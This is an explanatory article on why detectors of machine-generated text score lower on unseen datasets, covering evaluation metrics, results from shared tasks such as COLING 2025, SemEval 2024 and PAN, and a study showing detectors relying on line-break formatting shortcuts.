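# Why detectors of machine-generated text lose accuracy on unseen datasets, and how cross-validation estimates the loss

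## What does a detector's validation score measure?

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a given text. Teachers use detectors to check student essays, publishers use them to check manuscripts, and some websites offer them to readers. Developers usually report a validation score, which measures how well the detector did on labelled texts they set aside during training. Scores above 95% are common, but the same detector often does much worse on texts that other people collected, from other language models and other kinds of writing. How well a validation score predicts a detector's performance on a particular essay therefore depends on where the test texts came from.

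### Two kinds of detector

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that assigns each text a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is machine-written. Someone must choose a threshold to turn this number into a verdict. Texts that score at or above the threshold count as machine-written, and the rest count as human. The obvious default is 0.5, but a university worried about false accusations can raise it to 0.9 or 0.99.

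A fine-tuned detector begins as a general-purpose language model. Shen and colleagues used RoBERTa, which its makers had trained to fill in missing words, in versions with 125 million and 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). RoBERTa turns a text into a list of numbers, and they added a single linear layer that converts this list into two outputs, one for human and one for machine. The detector is then trained on labelled examples. The loss on each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Learning any regularity that separates the two classes lowers the loss, whether it is a pattern in the output of the generator (the language model that wrote the machine texts) or an accident of how somebody collected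 the files.

A zero-shot detector skips this training. It runs the text through an existing language model and computes a statistic from the probability that the model assigns to each token, or word piece, given the tokens before it. The best-known statistic is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20 on that text. Generators tend to pick probable tokens, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. *DivScore* (2025) lists several alternatives, including the rank of each token in the model's ordering of candidates and the curvature of the log-probability, which a detector estimates by altering the text slightly and scoring it again. Binoculars, a widely used zero-shot detector, divides perplexity by a second quantity that compares the next-token predictions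 of two models, according to *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025). Zero-shot methods still typically use labelled texts to calibrate which values count as machine-like, according to *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese detection benchmark.

### How developers build and divide a corpus

The human half of a labelled corpus usually consists of existing documents, such as abstracts of scientific papers, conference reviews or exam essays. For the machine half, the corpus builders give a generator the title, question or keywords that go with a human text and ask it to write the same kind of document. Both halves then cover the same subjects, so a detector cannot do well merely by recognising the subject. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) audits ten sets of scientific documents and keeps only machine texts that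 a generator wrote from a title or prompt. It leaves out machine rewrites of human texts, which are closer to co-writing and pose a different problem.

A dataset's builders know which texts are machine-written because they generated them, but they have to rely on provenance to label texts as human-written. Shen and colleagues used peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and treated reviews as human-written only through 2022, since later reviewers may have had help from a chatbot. The human texts in such a dataset therefore all predate a cutoff, while the detector will be used on text that people write after it.

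The next step is to split the data. Wang and colleagues ran a public competition on detection at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. For its English track, they merged three existing collections, removed repeated texts and split the rest at random in a 7:3 ratio, giving 610,767 training texts and 261,758 validation texts (which they call the development set). They trained their own baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, for three passes over the training texts and kept the version that did best on the validation texts. Choosing a version this way slightly inflates its validation score, so careful developers also set aside a test split that they don't use until the end.

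A random split can also put very similar texts in both the training and validation sets. Several reviews of one paper discuss the same method and the same flaws, so Shen and colleagues kept all reviews of a paper together when they divided their training material into 90% for training and 10% for validation. K-fold cross-validation repeats the random split so that each text is tested once, but every test set still comes from the same pool.

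Unlike a test split from that pool, a held-out collection has generators, domains or a collection method that did not appear in training. (A domain is the subject matter and genre of a text, such as news or student essays.) The final test in the COLING competition was a held-out collection of 73,941 texts from sources that the training data did not include. Researchers do not always keep the two separate in their terminology. Shen and colleagues, for example, use "held-out" both for a benchmark's ordinary test split and for a domain that they removed from training, so readers have to check the set-up to know which one a score refers to.

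### The metrics, from one table

Suppose a detector scores 2,000 validation texts, half of them human, with these invented results:

| Detector's score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 10 | 700 |
| 0.5 up to 0.9 | 40 | 200 |
| Below 0.5 | 950 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 50 human texts and 900 machine texts. Its accuracy, the share of all texts that it labels correctly, is (950 + 900) / 2,000, or 92.5%. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that it flags, is 5%. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts that it flags, is 90%.

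Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of texts given a class's label that belong to that class, and recall, the share of texts in the class that got the label. The machine class has a precision of 900/950 and a recall of 900/1,000, so its F1 is 0.923. The human class has a precision of 950/1,050 and a recall of 950/1,000, so its F1 is 0.927. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.925, which matches accuracy almost exactly, but the two measures differ when one class is larger and the detector gives its label to too many texts. About 62.5% of the English training texts in the COLING competition were machine-written. A program that labelled everything as machine would have an accuracy of 62.5% on them and a macro-F1 of only 0.385. Wang and colleagues ranked the competitors by macro-F1 and treated accuracy as secondary.

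TPR at 1% FPR is the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold is just high enough that it flags only 1% of the human texts. In the table, that threshold is 0.9, where the detector flags 10 human texts and catches 700 machine texts, so its TPR is 70%. Shen and colleagues report this metric, and sometimes a stricter version at 0.1% FPR, because people who use detectors work with a fixed threshold and because wrongly flagging a human writer is harmful. Measuring performance at such low rates requires many human texts. With only 1,000, a threshold at 0.1% FPR depends on a single document.

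AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every machine text scores higher than every human text. The texts in the table form a million pairs of one human and one machine text. If texts in the same row count as tied, the machine text scores higher in 883,000 pairs and ties in 110,000, so the AUROC is 0.938.

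A teacher would most like to know the probability that a flagged text is machine-written. None of these figures measures that probability, which depends on how common machine-written texts are. If 100 essays out of 2,000 were machine-written, the detector in the table would flag 90 of those 100 at a threshold of 0.5. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 human essays, so more than half of the flagged essays would be the students' own work.

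### The assumption behind the score

A validation score is an average over a sample of texts drawn at random from the same pool as the training texts. It estimates how the detector would do on more texts from that pool, and with a quarter of a million validation texts the estimate is very precise. Shen and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}_{source}$ for the population of training texts and $\mathcal{D}_{target}$ for the population on which they evaluate the detector. The validation score is a good guide to future use if the two populations are the same. Any difference between them is a distribution shift, and adding more validation texts from the source would not reveal it.

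The populations can differ in many ways. Companies keep releasing new generators, and people use them before a detector's developers have any of their output to train on. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for mathematical papers, imitated this by training on text from fourteen models and testing on text from a fifteenth. Prompts also vary, and a student who asks a chatbot to polish a draft gets a different sort of text from one who asks for the whole essay. The domain may be new, as when an editor applies a detector trained on peer reviews to short stories. The length may differ too. The scanning feature on the newsletter platform Substack accepts posts of 100 words or more (Weinreich, *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community*, 2026), while a publisher may scan a whole novel.

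Differences in how the texts were collected are easier to overlook. In some of the corpora that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine abstracts were single unbroken blocks. That difference may not exist in other datasets. Human writing also changes over time. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026), worries that he has begun to internalise the way a chatbot thinks, and he rewrites his own sentences in the hope that Pangram, a commercial detector, will classify them as human.

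At a fixed threshold, a new generator can lower the TPR but doesn't change the FPR, which depends only on human texts. A new domain changes the human texts too, so it can also raise the FPR.

The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss:

$$\text{generalisation gap} = S(\mathcal{D}_{source}) - S(\mathcal{D}_{target})$$

Here $S$ is the detector's score, measured by the same metric in both terms. The English COLING baseline had an accuracy of 96.2% on the validation part and 74.9% on the final test, a gap of 21.3 points. Part of a gap may arise because the target is harder. Shen and colleagues tested fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on the same benchmarks that had supplied the detectors' training texts, and TPR at 1% FPR was 0.999 on the peer reviews but 0.801 on MAGE, a mixture of ten domains. A detector trained on the reviews and tested on MAGE would therefore show a gap of about 0.2 even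 if it did as well on MAGE as a detector trained there.

### Who relies on these scores

Schools use detectors on a large scale. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, according to Undark (2025). Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, which announced the end of the university's AI detection contract, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% FPR would mean almost 1,485 false flags. The calculation treats every piece as human-written, so the true number at that rate would be somewhat lower. Davis also reported that a third of the university's hearing-board cases over AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence came from a detector.

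A detector's score can have serious consequences for a student. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for an essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. The university put an integrity violation on his record and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents ran the same essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the university's finding, relying on an email in which the professor undercut his own accusation and on the university's unfair procedure. She did not rule on how often detectors err.

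Substack lets any reader use Pangram's detector to check the share of AI text in posts published since 21 July 2026 (McPhee 2026, *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*). Book publishers also use Pangram. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman 2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her after a publisher's scan raised suspicions, even though she produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman considers most complaints about accuracy out of date, and points out that a writer can use AI at every stage of revision, so drafts prove little about whether AI was used.

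Pangram claims one mistake in 24,000 cases, according to The Week. An editor would need to know which texts the company counted before applying that rate to fiction. If a detector misses machine-generated text, a publisher or a prize jury may pay for it as human work. In October 2026 Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, worth $13,000, with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. He says the story is all his own work. A developer can check a detector's verdict on a validation text against a known label, but nobody can do that for his story.

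## How far do scores fall on new collections?

Competition organisers can measure how far scores fall by testing detectors on texts of known origin from sources that the competitors didn't train on. In the largest of these tests, the organisers' own detectors lost 10 to 21 percentage points of accuracy. Under a strict limit on false positives, some detectors go from catching most machine texts to catching almost none. The losses vary widely, and a few scores go up.

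### The COLING 2025 competition

Because of the random split, the English training and development sets in the COLING competition had the same three sources: HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions; M4GT, which covers 14 generators; and MAGE, which covers 27. Wang and colleagues took two later sets from other collections. The first, called dev-test, has 32,557 texts. Its human texts come from the RAID collection and its machine texts from LLM-DetectAIve. The final test combines five more collections: essays for the IELTS English exam, two sets of peer reviews, and two mixtures called CUDRT and MixSet. For the essays and reviews, the organisers generated the machine texts with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1.

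A parallel multilingual track had its own baseline, a fine-tuned version of XLM-R, which is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Accuracy fell at each step in both tracks:

| Baseline | Development | Dev-test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, accuracy | 96.2% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| English, macro-F1 | 95.9 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual, accuracy | 95.2% | 84.7% | 74.7% |
| Multilingual, macro-F1 | 94.8 | 65.5 | 74.2 |

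The English baseline's error rate rose from 3.8% on the development texts to 25.1% on the test texts. A detector that always answered "machine" would have had an error rate of about 47% on the test.

In the multilingual track, the baseline had higher accuracy on the dev-test set than on the final test, but lower macro-F1. Machine texts make up 89% of the dev-test set, so always answering "machine" would have beaten the baseline's 84.7% accuracy there.

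Some of the English drop on dev-test reflects harder material. Its machine class includes human drafts that a generator polished and machine texts that a generator rewrote to sound more human. The drop on the final test is more surprising, because nearly two-thirds of that test is essays and peer reviews. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that M4GT already contained student essays and peer reviews. Having these genres in the training data evidently didn't prevent the drop when the essays came from another exam, the reviews from another collection and the machine texts from newer generators. The scores don't separate the effects of these changes.

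Of the 36 teams that entered the English track, 14 beat the baseline's macro-F1 of 73.4. The winner, the Estonian company Advacheck, scored 83.1, the next two teams were within 0.3 points of it, and the lowest score was 44.9. Teams could train only on the organisers' data, but they saw the dev-test texts during development and got the labels when the test phase began, so they had some warning that the sources would change. The winning score slightly overestimates how well such a detector would do on yet another collection, because a system comes first partly by happening to suit the particular test. Even so, it was almost 13 points below what a plain RoBERTa had scored on the development set.

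### A competition with no new sources

Another competition at the same workshop kept the sources fixed. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used RAID, which covers eight domains and 11 generators, and told competitors about all of them in advance. They held out individual articles rather than whole domains or generators, setting aside 200 human documents from each domain and every machine text based on them. They measured TPR at 5% FPR, with a separate threshold for each domain.

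Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The best one, from Leidos, caught 99.4% of the machine texts, and Pangram's caught 99.3%. The Leidos detector's rate ranged from 98.3% on Reddit posts to 100% on recipes. A detector that catches 99.4% of machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of human texts would have an accuracy of 97.2% on an equal mix of the two, which is close to the English baseline's 96.2% on the COLING development set.

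Neither a more powerful detector nor an easier dataset explains the difference between the two competitions. Leidos fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the first competition's baseline model. RAID's training part has 13,371 human texts, exactly the number that Wang and colleagues took from RAID for their dev-test set, so the human texts that were unfamiliar to detectors in one competition were very probably training material in the other.

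In the second competition too, one team, 1-800-SHARED-TASKS, did not train on RAID, and the better of its detectors caught 57.1% of the machine texts. The team had designed its method to find where authorship changes within a document, so new data may not fully explain the low score. The zero-shot detector Binoculars caught 79.0%. Another team's RoBERTa reached only 81.3%, even though the team had fine-tuned it on part of RAID.

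### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

A competition's final score averages over several new sources. To score sources separately, Shen and colleagues trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. Two of the benchmarks are MAGE and IntelLabs, the collection of conference reviews. A third, FAID, contains student theses and paper abstracts, some of which people and generators wrote together. The fourth, MIRAGE, covers five domains and 17 generators, but its training set has only 500 human texts, each paired with a version that GPT-3.5 polished.

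All four detectors read only the first 512 tokens of a text. The researchers used the smaller version of RoBERTa for IntelLabs and FAID and the larger one for MAGE and MIRAGE, to match the detectors that each benchmark's creators had reported. The table shows TPR at 1% FPR, with AUROC in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
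| IntelLabs | 0.999 (1.000) | 0.034 (0.533) | 0.340 (0.785) | 0.262 (0.752) |
| MAGE | 0.529 (0.931) | 0.801 (0.982) | 0.038 (0.718) | 0.242 (0.787) |
| FAID | 0.832 (0.949) | 0.035 (0.551) | 0.924 (0.997) | 0.375 (0.828) |
| MIRAGE | 0.891 (0.995) | 0.119 (0.605) | 0.042 (0.920) | 0.784 (0.976) |

The average true positive rate is 88% when a detector is tested on its own benchmark and 31% when it is tested on another. The MAGE detector catches 80% of the machine texts on its own benchmark, 53% on IntelLabs, 24% on MIRAGE and 4% on FAID. A detector that scored texts at random would catch 1%, so the four results between 3% and 5% are only slightly better than guessing.

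These figures also overstate how well the detectors would perform in real use, because each threshold comes from the new benchmark's own human texts. A university or publisher seldom has a labelled sample of the texts it wants to check. With the old threshold, the detector could flag far more than 1% of human texts.

How well detectors transfer between two benchmarks depends strongly on the direction. The MAGE detector detects 53% of the machine texts on IntelLabs, but the IntelLabs detector detects only 3% on MAGE. The MIRAGE detector detects 89% on IntelLabs, while the IntelLabs detector detects 26% on MIRAGE. This is partly because some benchmarks are easier than others. Every detector from another benchmark does fairly well on IntelLabs, which has one genre and five generators, and badly on MAGE. Shen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 output. It detected 20%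 on MAGE, more than any of the three newer detectors from other benchmarks, which they attribute to the older generators in MAGE. On the remaining benchmarks it detected between 1% and 11%.

The difficulty of the target can't explain differences between detectors on the same benchmark. MAGE has the most varied training data of the four, yet on IntelLabs its detector does worst of the three trained on other collections. The best of those three is the MIRAGE detector, which trained on only 1,000 texts. On FAID, the IntelLabs detector does best of the three trained on other collections, and the MAGE detector does worst. The size of a detector's generalisation gap therefore depends on both the training collection and the target, so a developer can't measure it on one target and assume it holds for others.

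The researchers trained each detector in this table once, from one random seed, so small differences in score could be due to chance, though the gap between 0.53 and 0.03 is unlikely to be. The comparison with FAID also involves a change in what counts as machine text. The FAID detector's score is one minus the probability that a text is purely human, so it counts jointly written texts as machine text.

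A new collection can also be easier than the old one. When Shen and colleagues ran the MAGE detector on HC3, it caught 89.6% of the machine texts at 1% FPR, compared with 80.1% on MAGE's own test set. The HC3 results ranged from 82% on medical questions to 97% on financial ones. ChatGPT is the only generator in HC3, while MAGE has 27. The generalisation gap here is about minus 0.1, which reflects differences between the two test sets more than the detector's ability to generalise.

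The size of the drop also depends on the metric, and AUROC alone can make it look negligible. The same researchers tested the MAGE detector on news, dialogue summaries, biomedical questions and film reviews, with machine texts from GPT-4. Its average recall over the two classes fell from 89.2% to 76.0%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.982 to 0.969.

### SemEval 2024

Organisers were already changing the sources between development and test before COLING. In *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) gave competitors English training texts from five domains (Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews), with machine texts from four generators. The development set kept the five domains but took all its machine texts from a fifth generator, BLOOMz. For the test, the organisers switched to student essays and added GPT-4, without telling competitors beforehand.

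The fine-tuned RoBERTa baseline had an accuracy of 88.5% on the essays. Only 15 of about 125 teams beat it, but the winner, Genaios, reached 96.9% with a trained classifier that used the probabilities four Llama 2 models assigned to each token. The official ranking covers only the test, so we can't tell from it which systems rose or fell after development. But Genaios can have lost at most about three points, even if its development score was perfect. A large drop on a new domain is therefore common but not inevitable.

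Teams in the middle of the ranking erred mostly by flagging human writing as machine-written. The team ranked 62nd of 124 had an accuracy of 75.4%. It caught 99% of the machine-written essays, but its precision of 68% implies that it also flagged about half of the students' essays.

### The PAN competitions

Scores have fallen less in the main detection task of PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. The training and validation texts for 2025 were essays, news and 19th-century fiction. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), competitors could expect the test to include new models and unknown methods of disguising machine-generated text, but no change of domain. These methods included paraphrasing and prompts to write like a seven-year-old, so the results combine the effects of distribution shift and deliberate evasion.

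The main score is the mean of five measures, including AUROC and F1. For Advacheck, Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025) reported a validation score of 99.95%. Validation scores for three baselines appear in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), for a split with the same numbers of human and machine texts as in 2025. Bevendorff and colleagues give the test results for all four:

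| Detector | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Advacheck | 0.9995 | 0.924 |
| Classifier based on word sequences | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Compression | 0.786 | 0.790 |

The two detectors with the highest validation scores lost the most, and the weakest one gained slightly. Advacheck's lead over a simple classifier that uses 1,000 short word sequences shrank from two points to almost nothing. The four detectors stayed in the same order, so the validation scores were still of some use in choosing among them, though they overestimated how well the best ones would do.

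The comparison is rough. The organisers used the validation texts both to choose the word sequences and to tune the thresholds of the other two baselines, which inflates the validation scores. The test score is an average over separate subsets, so a small, difficult subset counts as much as a large, easy one.

Macko won among the 24 entries, scoring 0.989 on the test. Macko had fine-tuned a much larger model, with 14 billion parameters, on training data that included some disguised texts, and used 2,000 texts from 18 other detection datasets to choose between versions of the detector.

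A second task at PAN 2025 asked detectors to sort texts into six kinds of human and machine collaboration, such as human drafts that a machine had polished. The baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had a macro-recall (the share of each class identified correctly, averaged over the classes) of 68.7% on the development set but only 48.3% on the test set. Its accuracy barely changed, from 56.7% to 57.1%. Texts that a person began and a machine continued made up 51% of the development set and only 16% of the test set. Accuracy, unlike macro-recall, depends on the mix of classes, so this change probably concealed a large drop in performance. The best team's macro-recall on the test set was 64.5%, still below the baseline's on the development set.

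Condrey (2026) entered a system in the main detection task at PAN 2026 and reports its official results in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*. The system came seventh, with a mean score of 0.887. The same configuration had an AUROC of 0.891 on the new test set, but scored 0.979 on the previous year's.

The fall was much larger in a new task, which asked whether a person or an AI system had written the reasoning that leads to an answer. All the training examples were mathematical, while 84% of the test came from business, finance and coding. Condrey's first classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.97 on the validation set and 0.69 on the test. A revised version with different features scored 0.89 in validation and also 0.69 on the test, so the validation scores showed a clear difference between two classifiers that performed equally well on the new material. Condrey eventually won the task with 0.85, mainly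 by having two Claude models classify the texts and using the trained classifier only when their answers differed.

Condrey blames the first classifier's failure on features specific to a particular generator or answer format, which the new texts lacked. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, similarly suggests that detectors overfit to features of their training dataset.

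## What do detectors learn that fails to transfer?

Training can easily produce the dependence on dataset-specific features that Condrey and Thorat suspect. If every human text in a collection contains a double space and almost no machine text does, a detector that checks for double spaces will have a very low loss, even though double spaces have nothing to do with authorship. This kind of cue, called a shortcut, separates the classes in one dataset because of how that dataset was built, and may not separate them in others.

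A strong shortcut also limits what else the detector learns. With the logarithmic loss that developers use for fine-tuning, a text's influence on the parameters is proportional to the difference between the detector's probability and the correct label. Once the detector gives a machine-generated text a 0.99 probability of being machine-generated, that text has about a fiftieth of the influence it had at 0.5. The detector then learns little from subtler differences in wording, some of which might have carried over to other collections. The validation score doesn't reveal the problem, because the validation texts contain the same shortcut.

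### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how high a classifier's error can be on a new population. Their theorem concerns a whole family of classifiers, written $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the detectors one could get by changing RoBERTa's parameters. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the source population and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the target. Then every classifier in the family satisfies

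$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_{source}, \mathcal{D}_{target}) + \lambda$$

The published version has a further term for the uncertainty that comes from estimating the divergence $d$ on a finite sample.

A validation split estimates the source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$. The divergence depends on the texts but not on their labels. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs. The best joint classifier is the member of the family with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and the last term, $\lambda$, is that sum. If $\lambda$ is large, no detector in the family can do well on both populations.

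The proof of the inequality adds three bounds. On the target, $h$'s error rate is at most the best joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most half the divergence higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

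An invented example shows why the bound can't predict the size of a drop. Suppose half the texts in both the source and the target are human. In the source, all the human texts and none of the machine texts have line breaks in mid-sentence. In the target, no text has them. A detector that labels texts with these line breaks as human and all others as machine makes no errors on the source and gets half the target texts wrong. If the family also contains a detector that labels everything as machine, the two disagree on half the source texts and none of the target texts, so half the divergence is at least 0.5. A third detector in the family uses word choice and has a 5% error rate on both populations. The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every detector in the family, so the bounds differ only by source error. The bound is therefore 5 percentage points higher for the word-choice detector,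 whose error rate doesn't change, than for the line-break detector, whose error rate rises from 0 to 50%.

Ben-David and colleagues tried an approximation of the bound on classifiers trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, with clothing reviews as the target. They estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, and they note that the calculated values are not numerical proxies for the true error. The estimate was still informative, because more distant product types led to higher error. They left out $\lambda$, which they took to be negligible for reviews. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target texts, and a developer with enough of those could measure the detector's error on them directly.

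The bound is more useful when the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, because the target error then can't be much higher than the source error. A developer who wants to rely on a validation score has to argue that both are small.

### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a very similar shortcut in widely used datasets. Six of their ten collections contain arXiv abstracts and peer reviews from M4 and two competition datasets derived from it, SemEval 2024 and COLING 2025. The other four are the paper introductions in IDMGSP, the computer science and physics abstracts in GPABench2, and the abstracts in CHEAT.

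For each collection, they trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability) on 27 features that ignore which words a text contains. The features include the average length of sentences and words, the share of distinct words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capital letters and line breaks. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation on up to 20,000 texts per collection. They then normalised the texts, replacing line breaks and runs of spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and repeated the test. They also tried four formatting features alone: the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The table shows seven of the ten collections:

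| Collection | 27 features, macro-F1 | Same, after normalising | Four formatting features, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| COLING 2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

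In the three arXiv collections, the four formatting features separate the classes almost perfectly, and normalising the texts lowers the macro-F1 of the full set by 0.20 to 0.27. In the other seven collections, normalising changes the score by less than 0.03.

The cause is the line wrapping that the human abstracts kept from their source files. Their median line is 76 characters long, close to the traditional limit of 80, while the median for the machine abstracts is about 480. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval collections also contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine abstracts do, so checking for a double space classifies SemEval's arXiv abstracts with 99% accuracy. COLING's version no longer has this difference, but 91% of its human abstracts still contain line breaks, compared with 26% of its machine abstracts.

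Formatting barely differs between the human and machine abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT, yet the 27 features still separate them well, mainly by average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider this a real difference in style that a detector may legitimately use. However, ChatGPT generated all the machine texts in both collections, so the difference may be specific to ChatGPT.

They also compare the 27-feature classifier with the winners of the SemEval and COLING competitions, whose scores it matches or exceeds on some collections. That comparison favors the classifier because the competitors were tested on essays and reviews from new sources, while the classifier's test texts came from the same pool as its training texts. A fairer comparison is with the three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran on random splits of the same collections. The best result on any arXiv collection was 0.868,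 from the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT.

### Do detectors use the formatting?

A detector may ignore a cue that is present in the data, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested whether detectors use formatting by changing the formatting of machine texts but not the words. For each collection, they measured line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes in the human texts, and reformatted the machine texts to match. They call the result a format counterfactual. A program checked that each new version had the same letters and digits in the same order as the original.

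Some detectors might change their classifications after any reformatting, so as a control, the researchers also reformatted the same machine texts to match the typical formatting of machine texts in that collection. The difference between the effect of this edit and the effect of applying human formatting shows how much the detector responds to human formatting in particular.

They applied both edits to 500 machine texts from each of the ten collections and ran three public detectors that had not been trained on any of those collections. On the arXiv abstracts, the counterfactual flipped a larger share of each detector's correct verdicts to "human" than the placebo did. The difference was 42 to 58 percentage points for the RoBERTa detector released with HC3, 23 to 35 points for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and 5 to 18 points for RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model.

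These figures cover only machine texts that a detector had originally caught, and the HC3 detector caught just 32% to 44% of the arXiv ones. Those may have been the texts with the most machine-like formatting, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore prefer a measure that covers all 500 texts, the fall in the detector's average score beyond the fall with the placebo. It was 0.20 to 0.27 for the HC3 detector, 0.12 to 0.14 for the GPT-2 detector and about zero for RADAR. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed verdicts, but in the results that range belongs to the fall in score.)

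The formatting difference runs the other way in IDMGSP, where about 24% of the machine introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, the placebo should reverse more of its correct verdicts there than the counterfactual does. The placebo reversed 41.8% of them, and the counterfactual reversed 7.9%. The edits had no clear effect in CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting.

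When the researchers gave human texts the formatting of machine texts, at most 2% of any detector's correct classifications changed. These detectors treat line breaks as a sign of human writing, but they don't treat the absence of line breaks as a sign of machine writing. A machine-written abstract could therefore escape detection just because somebody copied it from a file with fixed line lengths.

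### What the tokenizer removes

A detector can use line breaks only if its tokenizer, the program that cuts a text into tokens, preserves them. RoBERTa's tokenizer does. The tokenizer of DeBERTa-v3, another pretrained model that developers often fine-tune as a detector, merges runs of spaces and drops line breaks, so the model receives the same tokens whether or not someone has normalised the whitespace.

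Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each collection, keeping near-duplicate texts on the same side of the split. On the three arXiv collections, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997 and DeBERTa only 0.687 to 0.773, about as well as the 27-feature classifier did on normalised text. They tested one size of DeBERTa, trained for three passes, and accept that a larger or better-tuned version might score higher. Even so, much of RoBERTa's advantage comes from line breaks, so comparing the two models on these benchmarks would exaggerate how much better it is at detecting machine text.

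The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound depends on the family of classifiers as well as on the data, so the tokenizer also affects it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which a linear and a nonlinear classifier produce different divergences for the same pair of datasets. Line breaks can never make two DeBERTa detectors classify a text differently, so a change in line breaks adds nothing to the divergence for DeBERTa, though it can add a lot for RoBERTa.

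### Training on normalised text

RoBERTa's near-perfect scores did not carry over to other datasets. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the detectors they had trained on the arXiv abstracts on the four collections outside the M4 family, where line breaks don't mark human texts. Every detector had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on all four, the same score a program would get by giving every text the same label when half are human. The detectors had apparently learned to look for line breaks and little else.

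The researchers repeated the experiment after normalising the training texts, and the average rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The detector trained on COLING's abstracts gained the most, reaching about 0.74. The one trained on M4's abstracts reached only about 0.53, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Removing the shortcut allowed the detectors to learn something that transfers, though some learned little.

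The improvement looks smaller when the average covers all ten training collections and all their targets:

| Detector | Own collection | Other collections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, raw text | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa, normalised text | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| DeBERTa, raw text | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
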